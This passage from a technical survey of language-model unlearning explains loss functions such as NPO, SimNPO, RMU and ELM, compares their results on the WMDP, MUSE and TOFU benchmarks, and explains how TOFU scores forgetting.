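When the text has become a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, the weight is almost zero if *b* is 1, but still about three quarters of its starting value if *b* is 0.1. As *b* approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 everywhere, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

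Because *r* describes the whole text, it can fall a hundredfold when each token becomes only slightly less likely. In an answer of 50 tokens, *r* reaches 0.01 when each token becomes about 9 per cent less likely. A high *b* can therefore end the forgetting of a long text while the model can still easily predict most of its words.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance the weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. In their 2024 tests on TOFU, only NPO with a retain term made the model meaningfully forget 10 per cent of the authors while keeping most of its utility. Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and utility, but at a weight of 5 forgetting got worse again. The researchers suggest that the retain term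 helps because it preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the fact in it, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as a retrained model would.

NPO slows the collapse but doesn't always prevent it. The loss reaches its minimum only when the probability of the text reaches zero, so training keeps lowering that probability, though with a weaker and weaker gradient. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' tests on MUSE, NPO without a retain term scored zero on both the forgotten and the retained material, as gradient ascent did. Later variants keep the NPO loss but change the optimisation method, for example by using sharpness-aware minimisation, to make the forgetting harder to undo.

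### SimNPO and the question of when to stop

Comparing each text with the original model causes two problems, which Fan, Liu and colleagues call *reference model bias*. Every text starts with *r* at 1, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent and can do much of its damage in the first pass through the data. NPO also measures how far each text's probability has fallen from its starting value, even though some texts were easy to forget and others were deeply memorised. On TOFU, they found that NPO worked better on the longer half of the answers, with a *forget quality* of 0.81, than on the shorter half, with 0.58. Forget quality is a statistical score for how closely the answers match a retrained model's, where 1 is a perfect match.

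Their method, *SimNPO*, drops the original model from the formula and adjusts for length instead. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the text, the loss in its standard form is

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\log\left(1 + P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\,b/|y|}\right)$$

Let *g* be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the text's tokens. The weight on the gradient-ascent push is then

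$$\frac{2g^{b}}{1+g^{b}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

With *b* at 2.5, the first fraction is about 0.87 for a text whose tokens have an average probability of 0.9, and about 0.04 for one whose tokens average 0.2. NPO gives both texts a weight of 1 at the start. Dividing by the length stops long answers from dominating simply because they have more tokens.

In the 2024 experiments, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 when forgetting 5 per cent of the TOFU authors, against 0.79 for NPO, with nearly the same utility. Later comparisons are more mixed. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ranked SimNPO first among eight methods on ten measures, but noted weaknesses in the ranking procedure. In tests by McKinney and colleagues, SimNPO's forget quality was 0.63 when forgetting 5 per cent of the authors and only 0.02 at 10 per cent, below the usual threshold of 0.05 for meaningful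 forgetting.

With SimNPO, developers still have to decide how long to train. They usually fix the number of steps in advance, or save many versions of the model and test them all afterwards. Di Gennaro and colleagues built a stopping rule into their method, *margin self-correction* (MASC). At each position in a forget-set text, MASC compares the logit of the original next token with a combined score for the most likely alternatives. It trains against only the tokens whose logits are still too far above that score, and stops when few enough of them remain.

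This rule guarantees an upper limit on the probability of repeating a passage word for word, but not on the probability of paraphrasing it. For example, if 80 of a passage's 100 tokens each have a probability of at most 0.5, given the words before them, the probability of producing the entire passage exactly is at most 0.5 to the power of 80, or about one in a trillion trillion. MASC took 88 seconds on TOFU, compared with 542 for SimNPO and 856 for NPO.

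### Where the probability goes

All these losses specify which text should become less likely, but not what should replace it. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others.

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.80, the next most likely token 0.15, and all remaining tokens 0.05 combined. If training lowers only the correct token's logit until its probability is 0.20, every other token becomes four times as likely. The second token rises to 0.60 and the remaining tokens to 0.20 combined. If the second token begins a different wording of the same fact, the model now states the fact that way.

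*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* and tracks it during training. At first, both gradient ascent and NPO made close paraphrases of the forgotten answers more likely. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so badly that the effect faded, but the effect persisted under NPO. A test that checks only for the original wording would count those paraphrases as successful forgetting.

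According to *ReLearn* (2025), if training continues after the top token's probability has fallen, it suppresses the likely tokens that took its place, and the probability eventually spreads over random ones. So the model can first leak the unwanted information in new words and then produce incoherent text. If a model puts nearly all its probability on a single token, there may be no likely alternative, and the probability spreads over random tokens immediately.

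### Conflicting gradients and irrelevant tokens

The forget and retain terms often push the same weights in opposite directions. This can happen when a model is trained to forget virology but retain immunology, because the two fields share much of their vocabulary and many of their facts. If the forget gradient is ten times as large as the retain gradient, adding them makes almost every step follow the forget gradient.

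Ren and colleagues describe a remedy by Bu and colleagues that rescales both gradients to length 1. Let $g_r$ and $g_f$ be the gradients of the ordinary training loss on the retain and forget sets. The training then moves the weights against the direction

$$\frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert} - \frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert}$$

For a small enough step, this lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. The effect shrinks as their directions get closer. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, each loss changes by only a tenth as much as it would if the gradients were at right angles. Rescaling prevents one goal from overwhelming the other, but it can't separate knowledge that the model stores in the same place.

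Other methods separate the updates for forgetting from those for retaining. Kim and colleagues sort the parameters by their relevance to each goal. They freeze those that matter most for utility, apply gradient ascent to those tied to the forget set, and train the others on the retain set. Zhong and colleagues found that much of the conflict between the two goals comes from momentum, the running average of past gradients that most training programs use to smooth their steps. They give each goal its own average, so that earlier forgetting steps don't distort later retaining ones.

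Developers can also reduce the conflict by choosing which tokens to make less likely. Ren and colleagues give the example of a forget set containing the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in it, including "was born in", which is needed in many other sentences. One selective method picks out the whole texts that the model has memorised most strongly. Another picks stretches of improbable tokens because these are more likely to contain the sensitive details, and a third trains a detector to score each token.

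### Second-order methods

A gradient computed on the forget set shows how changing each weight would affect the loss on that set, but not how much it would disturb the model's other behaviour. *Second-order* methods also use curvature, which is how quickly the slope of a loss changes as the weights change, so they can favour changes that barely affect the loss on the retain set.

McKinney and colleagues' method, *K-FADE*, published in February 2026, is a current example. It looks for the small change in the weights, δ, that raises the loss on the forget set the most for a given disturbance of the retain set. They measure the disturbance by KL divergence, which for small changes is approximately

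$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta$$

where the matrix *G*, the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, records how sensitive the model's retain-set predictions are to each pair of weights. The best direction is then

$$\delta \propto G^{-1}\,\nabla L_F$$

where $L_F$ is the loss that the method wants to raise on the forget set. The inverse of *G* shrinks the change wherever the retain set is sensitive.

Suppose a model has two weights that matter equally for the forget set, but the retain set is 100 times as sensitive to the first as to the second. Gradient ascent moves both weights by the same amount. The Gauss–Newton step moves the first weight only a hundredth as far as the second, and produces about five times as much forgetting for the same disturbance of the retain set.

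For a model with seven billion parameters, *G* would have about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. K-FADE uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately and represents its part of *G* by two much smaller matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, K-FAC stores about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. An earlier second-order method, SOUL, kept only the diagonal of its curvature matrix and so ignored how weights interact. In McKinney and colleagues' tests, unlearning with diagonal approximations could also work well, but it reduced the model's utility much more.

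The procedure is:

1. Divide the forget set into as many parts as there will be steps.
2. Estimate *G* from the retain set and invert it, adding a small constant to keep the calculation stable.
3. Compute the gradient on one part of the forget set and multiply it by the inverse.
4. Scale the result so that each step disturbs the retain set by about the same amount, and add it to the weights.
5. Estimate *G* again and repeat with the next part.

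McKinney and colleagues first tested K-FADE on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. After eight steps, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 64.3 to 30.1 per cent in biology and from 44.7 to 27.7 per cent in cybersecurity. Guessing would give 25 per cent in either subject. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.4 to 57.2. RMU, which scrambles hidden representations, did about as well on these measures, but K-FADE changed the model's answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions less. Its average KL divergence was 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU.

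On TOFU, a single K-FADE step gave a forget quality of 0.85 when forgetting 10 per cent of the authors, compared with 0.02 for SimNPO. The utility score was 0.57, close to the retrained model's 0.61, but it doesn't reflect a large loss of knowledge about the authors the model was supposed to remember. On questions about them, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.52, against 0.98 for the retrained model. K-FADE can also make the model produce incoherent text about forgotten material. When asked what genre one of the forgotten authors wrote in, the model repeated the author's first name over and over.

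The most accurate estimate of *G* took about as long to compute as retraining on the TOFU data, although versions that used less compute worked nearly as well. Developers can save the change in the weights and reapply it after fine-tuning. K-FADE has no formal guarantee that it has removed anything, and McKinney and colleagues say it doesn't protect open-weight models against fine-tuning.

### Subtracting a task vector

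Task-vector subtraction fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Unlike gradient ascent, it doesn't reverse the training loss, which can't fall below zero, so the training can't run away. But the method assumes that moving the weights the opposite way will have the opposite effect. On the MUSE news task in 2024, Fan, Liu and colleagues found that the model's score for repeating the articles word for word rose from 58 to 77 instead of falling.

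Newer versions try to isolate the part of the change that comes from the forget set. Kim and colleagues fine-tune several copies with different settings and subtract only the changes that have the same direction in every copy. Geng and colleagues describe a method called Ethos, which splits the change into components and subtracts only those linked to the unwanted knowledge. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) proposes training a model to memorise the forget set more strongly while keeping its predictions on the retain set the same, then deriving the forgetting model from it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, this method forgets about as well as gradient ascent without the instability.

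### The cost in fluency and general ability

Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) ran every method on the same models and hardware, so their results on MUSE can be compared directly. The scores measure how well a model answers questions about the material it should forget and the material it should keep.

| Model | News: forget | News: keep | Books: forget | Books: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 66.5 | 54.9 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
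| Retrained | 32.6 | 55.3 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 25.3 | 34.4 | 0 | 41.2 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with KL term | 51.8 | 44.4 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| SimNPO | 45.8 | 37.0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| MASC | 19.4 | 23.1 | 30.9 | 65.3 |

On the book task, MASC comes close to the retrained model in both forgetting and retention, while NPO with a KL term retains nearly everything but forgets somewhat too much. On the news task, no method comes close. NPO with a KL term retains the most but leaves much of the material it was meant to remove, while MASC forgets too much and loses over half of what it was meant to keep. A good result on one forget set is therefore weak evidence about another. SimNPO's advantage over NPO depends on the retain term, since NPO with a KL term retained more than SimNPO on both tasks.

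Multiple-choice tests can miss much of the damage. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the twelve-method comparison, tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning on WMDP. NPO and RMU left the model with similar scores on multiple-choice tests of general ability. But NPO did much worse on tests of instruction following and mathematics in which the model had to write its own answers. On a question from the forgotten subject, the NPO model picked a wrong option, as intended, but produced nonsense when it had to reply freely.

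In that comparison, methods that lower the probability of text generally scored best of the three families at suppressing forgotten answers, but worst when Fan, Wang and colleagues weighed suppression together with general ability. One reason for both results is that a model that can no longer write a coherent answer won't produce the forgotten one either. Within this family, SimNPO best balanced suppression with general ability.

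Larger models may lose less utility when they unlearn. Di Gennaro and colleagues applied MASC and SimNPO to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on TOFU and found that the amount of forgetting stayed about the same, while larger models kept more of their utility. The largest model in their memorisation figures has seven billion parameters, which is still small for a language model.

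## How do methods that alter internal representations or train replacement answers work?

Some methods disturb the hidden representations that the model computes for forget-set text instead of lowering the text's probability. Others train the model to give a replacement answer.

### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes forget-set representations towards a random vector, along with the WMDP questions. The procedure is:

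1. Choose a layer fairly early in the model, such as layer 7.
2. Draw a random direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the layer's hidden representation, scaled to have length 1. This direction stays the same throughout training.
3. Run forget-set text through the model and measure how far each token's representation is from a fixed multiple of that direction.
4. Run retain-set text through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart their representations are.
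5. Adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it to reduce both distances, then repeat with new text.

For a forget-set text *F* and a retain-set text *R*, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the representation that the model being trained computes for token *t* at the chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is the frozen copy's. The random direction is *u*, and the developer chooses the number *c* that multiplies it. $|F|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of tokens in the two texts, and λ is again the weight on the retain loss. The double bars with the exponent 2 stand for squared distance.

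Suppose a representation had two numbers instead of thousands. If *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 6.5, the target is (3.9, 5.2). A token from a virology paper starts at (1, −2), so its squared distance from the target is 2.9² + 7.2², or about 60. If training moves it to (3.4, 4.9), the squared distance falls to 0.34. If a token from an ordinary encyclopaedia article moves from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9), the squared distance is only 0.02, but with λ at 1,200, a typical setting, it adds 24 to the loss. Training therefore allows hardly any change on retain-set text.

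Every token in the forget set has the same target, so the later layers receive similar inputs for tokens with quite different meanings. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) worked out that if these inputs are nearly the same whatever the question, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens are mostly noise around a fixed value. The researchers asked a model 3,260 WMDP questions before and after RMU and recorded the top score for each token it wrote. These scores were generally lower after RMU, meaning that the model was less confident in its words.

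On Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, where guessing gives 25. The overall score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by only one point, but scores fell sharply on its virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material that the model was supposed to keep. The retain set consisted of general Wikipedia text, so the training did not show the model which parts of virology were harmless. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because similar texts taught the model the unwanted material again. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing representations without regard to what they encode, and proposes disturbing them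 more selectively.

Li and colleagues also tested whether knowledge remained inside the model by training *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the hidden representations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. They then ran an automated search for strings of text that would get the model to answer. The search succeeded on the original 34-billion-parameter Yi model within 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

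The failed search is weaker evidence than it seems that RMU removed the knowledge. Dang and colleagues point out that this kind of search uses gradients to find which changes to the prompt would help. After RMU, the disturbed representation hardly depends on the prompt, so those gradients are close to zero and can't guide the search. The knowledge could still be in the weights. The LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* also describes RMU as scrambling activations.

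### Why the scale matters in deeper layers

Representations usually get longer, meaning farther from zero, as they pass through a model. Dang and colleagues applied RMU to each layer of Zephyr in turn, with *c* fixed at 6.5. It worked in layers 3 to 10 but not in layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the representations of forget-set text started out shorter than *c* and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than *c* and their length hardly changed, so the forget loss never came down. Later layers also react less to a disturbance of a given size, so they need a larger one.

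A developer could simply raise *c*, but Dang and colleagues found that larger values also reduced general knowledge. Their alternative, *Adaptive RMU*, sets the target separately for each text, using the length of its original representation:

$$\text{target} = \beta\,\lVert h_0 \rVert\,u$$

Adaptive RMU sets the length of each target to β times the length of the original representation, so with β at 5, a representation of length 2 gets a target of length 10. In layers 11 to 31, accuracy on the biology questions averaged 15.6 per cent lower than with ordinary RMU. At layer 7, where RMU already worked, Adaptive RMU reduced biology accuracy to 23.7 per cent, compared with 28.8 for RMU, but its MMLU score was also lower, at 55.0 against 56.8. The developer still has to choose β by trial and error, though one value can work for many layers.

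How well RMU works also depends on the model and the settings chosen. When another team tuned RMU for the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the model's MMLU score fell from 59.7 to 27.1, close to random guessing. Yet *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reports that RMU worked well on a Mistral model of the same size and did almost nothing on Llama, Qwen and Olmo models. RMU's strong results on Zephyr therefore don't reliably predict how it will perform on other models without careful tuning. RMU remains a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its own method only with RMU in tests on two larger models, and reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU scores for its own method.

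### Rerouting representations

The need to tune *c* was one reason why Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dropped the random target. Their method, *representation rerouting*, only requires the new representation to point in a different direction from the old one. It uses *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

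$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h_\theta \cdot h_0}{\lVert h_\theta \rVert\,\lVert h_0 \rVert}\right)$$

If the original representation is (1, −2), moving it to (2, 0) reduces the loss from 1 to about 0.45, and moving it to (2, 1) reduces it to zero. Moving it to (4, 2) also gives zero because the vector's length doesn't affect the loss. The "max" stops training once the vectors are at right angles. Without it, training would continue towards (−1, 2), which carries the same information with the signs reversed.

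Zou and colleagues add a retain loss like RMU's. Training starts with only the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

The method is meant to stop harmful answers of every kind, so its forget set contains such answers rather than textbooks or research papers. For models that already refuse harmful requests, the training examples often leave out the request and keep only the harmful answer. With the request included, the model's representations would reflect a refusal, and the training would disrupt that instead. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent on average across ten kinds of test, most of them deliberate attacks. The model's score for the quality of ordinary conversation hardly changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. These tests measure how often the model produces harmful answers, not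 whether its weights still hold the knowledge behind them.

Later methods such as latent adversarial training and TAR build on RMU to make the forgetting harder to undo. Ren and colleagues describe a method by Shen and colleagues that moves forget-set representations towards those of prompts the model already refuses or can't answer, instead of towards a random vector. One such prompt is a request for the capital of a nonsense word. The model then treats a question about the forgotten subject like one of those prompts.

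### "I don't know" and refusals

A simpler way to get a refusal is to train on the words themselves. "I don't know" training pairs each forget-set question *x* with a rejection, drawn from a list of different wordings, and applies the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -\log P_\theta(\text{rejection} \mid x)$$

Training can't lower this loss below zero, whereas gradient ascent can raise its loss without limit. The correct answer becomes less likely only because the rejection becomes more likely.

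Such a model may start to say "I don't know" to everything. A variant called IDK+AP (AP for "answer preservation") therefore also trains the model to prefer its normal answers over rejections on retain-set questions. In their comparison of twelve methods, Fan and colleagues found that IDK+AP still damaged general ability much more than direct preference optimisation did. They think the IDK+AP loss enforces rejection too strictly.

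Direct preference optimisation, with a refusal as the preferred answer, treats the correct answer as the rejected one. Let $r_+$ be the refusal's probability divided by its probability under the original model, and let $r_-$ be the same ratio for the correct answer. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_-}{r_+}\right)^{b}\right)$$

where *b* is the temperature setting, as in negative preference optimisation. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at about 0.69.

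Because the loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, it can fall while the correct answer stays as likely as before. Suppose the probability of the refusal rises from 1 to 20 per cent while that of the correct answer stays at 30 per cent. With *b* at 1, the loss falls to about 0.05, although the model is still more likely to give the correct answer than to refuse. Further training would make refusals more common, but the formula does not guarantee that the model loses the ability to give the correct answer.

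Fan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On multiple-choice tests, which have no option to refuse, models trained with rejections showed much less forgetting than models unlearned by other means. When models had to write their own answers, direct preference optimisation suppressed the targeted material best among the rejection-based methods, and it left instruction following and mathematics about as good as before. Fan and colleagues also ranked the methods on forgetting and general ability combined, and placed those that disturb representations, led by RMU, above rejection-based methods, led by direct preference optimisation.

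### Imitating a novice

A refusal reveals that the model has been trained to avoid a subject. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, wanted a model that would instead write fluently, like someone who knows nothing about it. In their method, *Erasure of Language Memory* (ELM), the original model supplies the target itself. It reads each forget-set text three times: without any introduction, with an introduction that presents the writer as an expert on the subject, and with one that presents the writer as a novice. The new model then learns to match the distribution

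$$P_{\text{target}}(v) \propto P_0(v)\left(\frac{P_0(v \mid \text{novice})}{P_0(v \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

for each possible next token *v*. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and η sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose the next token could be a precise technical term, a vague word or a change of subject:

| Next token | Original | As an expert | As a novice | Target when η = 1 |
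|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Vague word | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Change of subject | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The technical term loses most of its probability because an expert would use it far more often than a novice. ELM therefore specifies what should replace the forgotten text, without anyone writing the replacement. Gandikota and colleagues set η at 500, which gives the contrast between novice and expert far more weight than the original probabilities. They acknowledge that the change may sometimes be too strong, producing text that is fluent but makes little sense.

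A second loss keeps the model's predictions on retain-set text close to the original ones. For smaller models, a third loss trains the model on fluent continuations generated from the target distribution. The method updates only low-rank adapters on a few early layers. Training those layers in full instead made Zephyr forget slightly more, but its MMLU score was 45.2, compared with 56.6 with adapters.

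With adapters, ELM reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4 to 29.7 per cent, about the same as RMU. Gandikota and colleagues measured fluency by *perplexity*, which is how improbable the answers were according to another language model. Lower is better, and ELM scored 10.9 against RMU's 24.8. On two Llama models, RMU's answers had the lower perplexity, but RMU also removed much less knowledge. Biology accuracy on the eight-billion-parameter Llama base model was still 49.4 per cent after RMU, compared with 33.3 after ELM. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters did not need the third loss to stay fluent.

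### Different replies to the same question

Gandikota and colleagues asked their ELM model how a difference between the genomes of two virus families, alphaviruses and paramyxoviruses, affects vaccine development. The ELM row of the table summarizes the model's recorded reply. The other rows describe the reply expected from each method's objective.

| Method | Reply to the question |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | An explanation in technical terms, which may or may not be right |
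| RMU | Wrong or disconnected text, because the later layers can't tell what the question was |
| Representation rerouting | Text that breaks down once the model starts on the forbidden content |
| "I don't know" training | "I don't know", in one of several wordings |
| Direct preference optimisation | A refusal, though the correct answer may remain fairly likely |
| ELM | A vague guess that alphaviruses are "alpha dominant", then a remark that the subject sounds too dangerous |

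The ELM reply sounds like a novice's at first, but it calls a question about vaccines dangerous, which a model never trained on virology would have no basis for doing. The remark probably comes from the fluency training, in which the researchers inserted a sentence that calls the subject harmful and suggests a change of topic. Compared with a retrained reference model, this is a flaw, because it shows that the model can still identify the subject.

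Gandikota and colleagues also asked weakened versions of ELM the question. When they replaced the contrast between novice and expert with random targets, the model produced broken fragments. When they kept that contrast but used unrelated encyclopaedia text for the fluency training, it replied in good English that it would not discuss abortion. A fluent answer can therefore still be odd, which a perplexity score alone would not show.

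### Clamping features without changing the weights

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that rewrites a hidden representation as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the representation from that list. Each feature ideally stands for something a person can recognise, such as a mention of viruses. According to Ren and colleagues, Farrell and colleagues used one for unlearning. They looked for features that were often active on forget-set text but not on retain-set text. Whenever the model ran, they set those features to a negative number and passed the rebuilt representation to the next layer.

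*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) favours clamping over RMU partly because people can inspect the features, whereas RMU's changes to the weights are hard to interpret. But clamping is a form of activation steering, so it isn't direct unlearning, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp.

### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

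All these objectives can in principle target any kind of text, but one that removes facts may fail to remove a style of speech. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* tested this on four models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3.

To remove dangerous knowledge, the researchers modified RMU by replacing squared distance with cosine similarity in both losses and automatically adjusting the weight on the retain loss during training. The same loss reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent when they applied it to toxic language.

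They suspected that the models represent toxicity differently at different depths, so they trained a linear probe at each of several layers to tell toxic from harmless text. Each probe yields a direction in the hidden representations along which the two kinds of text differ. For most pairs of layers, the cosine similarity between these directions was below 0.5, so no single direction describes toxicity throughout the model.

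Their objective for toxicity therefore acts on nine layers at once, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model:

$$L_{\text{toxic}} = \sum_{i} \left(h_i \cdot d_i\right)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the representation of a toxic text's last token at layer *i*, and $d_i$ is that layer's toxicity direction. The loss reaches zero when $h_i$ and $d_i$ are at right angles at every chosen layer. Unlike RMU, this objective removes only the part of the representation that points along the toxicity direction. Training with it reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent.

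The researchers also combined forgetting and general knowledge into a score from 0 to 1, which is 0 if general knowledge falls to the level of guessing.

| Model | Knowledge: before | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: modified RMU | Toxicity: before | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: nine-layer objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
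| Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The nine-layer objective gave the best toxicity score on every model, though the gain was small except on Llama. The modified RMU gave the best knowledge score on three models but scored zero on Llama, most likely because it destroyed Llama's general knowledge.

The experiment supports choosing an objective to suit the target, but it doesn't show why this helps, because the toxicity objective differs from the knowledge objective in its number of layers, its choice of direction and its use of only the last token. In a further test on Llama, changing one or two layers left toxicity near its starting level, while changing three or more usually reduced it further, which suggests that the number of layers matters. The researchers did not try the toxicity objective on dangerous knowledge,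 so a multi-layer objective might work better for both.

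## Which benchmarks test direct unlearning, and what do their scores show?

A benchmark for direct unlearning sets the same task for every method. It specifies a trained model or a way to make one, what the model should forget, what it should keep, and how to score forgetting and retention. Both scores are necessary because a method could get a perfect score for forgetting by ruining the model.

The main benchmarks differ in when the model learned the material it is meant to forget. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers fine-tune a model on texts that were not in its training data, then try to make it forget some of them. They know exactly what they taught it, and they can make a retrained reference model with little compute by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. WMDP and RWKU target knowledge that models learned in pretraining. This is closer to the problem developers face, but there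 is usually no retrained reference model to compare with.

Researchers classify *Who's Harry Potter* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) differently. Fan and colleagues group it with the tests that first teach the model the material, while Dorna and colleagues say it uses an off-the-shelf model. The second description fits the original experiment better, because the model already knew the Harry Potter books from pretraining. The disagreement may come from the unlearning method, which trains a second copy of the model further on the books and uses the difference between the two copies to work out what to forget. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Eldan and Russinovich measured the model's familiarity with the books through text completions, token probabilities and questions, and found a large drop. A completion test might stop a sentence just before the names of Harry's two best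 friends. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites later work that found some of the information still in the model.

### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

TOFU consists of 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote their biographies from details the researchers fixed in advance, such as birthplace, genre and the parents' occupations. In a trial version without those details, most authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in the title.

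Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. Afterwards they also test it on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts to see how far any damage has spread.

One question in TOFU is "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" The correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." TOFU scores the model's knowledge of such an answer in three ways.

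*Answer probability* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for length:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

where *q* is the question, *a* the answer and |*a*| its number of tokens. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.144, and the fourth root of that is about 0.62.

*ROUGE-L recall* compares the model's written answer with the correct one. It finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order and divides its length by the number of words in the correct answer. The correct answer about Montenegro has ten words. If the model repeats the sentence but ends it with "Romance", it matches eight of them and scores 0.8, although the answer is wrong. The correct reply "Historical fiction" would score only 0.2. A model can also score well above zero without any training on the facts being tested. Maini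 and colleagues measured an average score of 0.36 for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before it was fine-tuned on text about the authors.

The *truth ratio* checks whether the model still prefers the right fact when the wording changes:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

All of these probabilities are adjusted for length. Suppose the reworded answer has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers average 0.12. The ratio is 0.2, so the right answer is five times as likely as the average wrong one. If unlearning changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.27, the ratio rises to 0.9 and the two are almost equally likely. A method that only makes the original sentence unlikely would leave the ratio low.

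*Forget quality*, the score used in the earlier comparisons of NPO and SimNPO, is calculated from the truth ratio. Researchers compute the ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. They apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two sets of ratios. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A value below 0.05 means the two models' ratios differ significantly.

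The p-value also depends on the number of questions. The curves have to differ by about 30 percentage points for it to fall below 0.05 when the model forgets two authors (40 questions), but only by about 10 points when it forgets 20 (400 questions). Scores for forget sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. In one study, for instance, SimNPO scored 0.63 when forgetting 10 authors and 0.02 when forgetting 20. The gap that gives 0.63 with 200 questions would give about 0.2 with 400, so the larger number of questions explains only part of the decline.

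Maini and colleagues calculate utility as the harmonic mean of nine scores, from the three measures on each of the three sets that the model should remember. One low score pulls this mean down sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 give 0.31, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.81.

Maini and colleagues tested four methods when they released TOFU in 2024, and none did well. In the smallest task, which was to forget two authors, no method's forget quality reached 0.05. In the larger tasks, the models that reached a high forget quality were unusable. Gradient difference did the most damage to knowledge close to the target. Scores fell sharply for the other invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for general facts.

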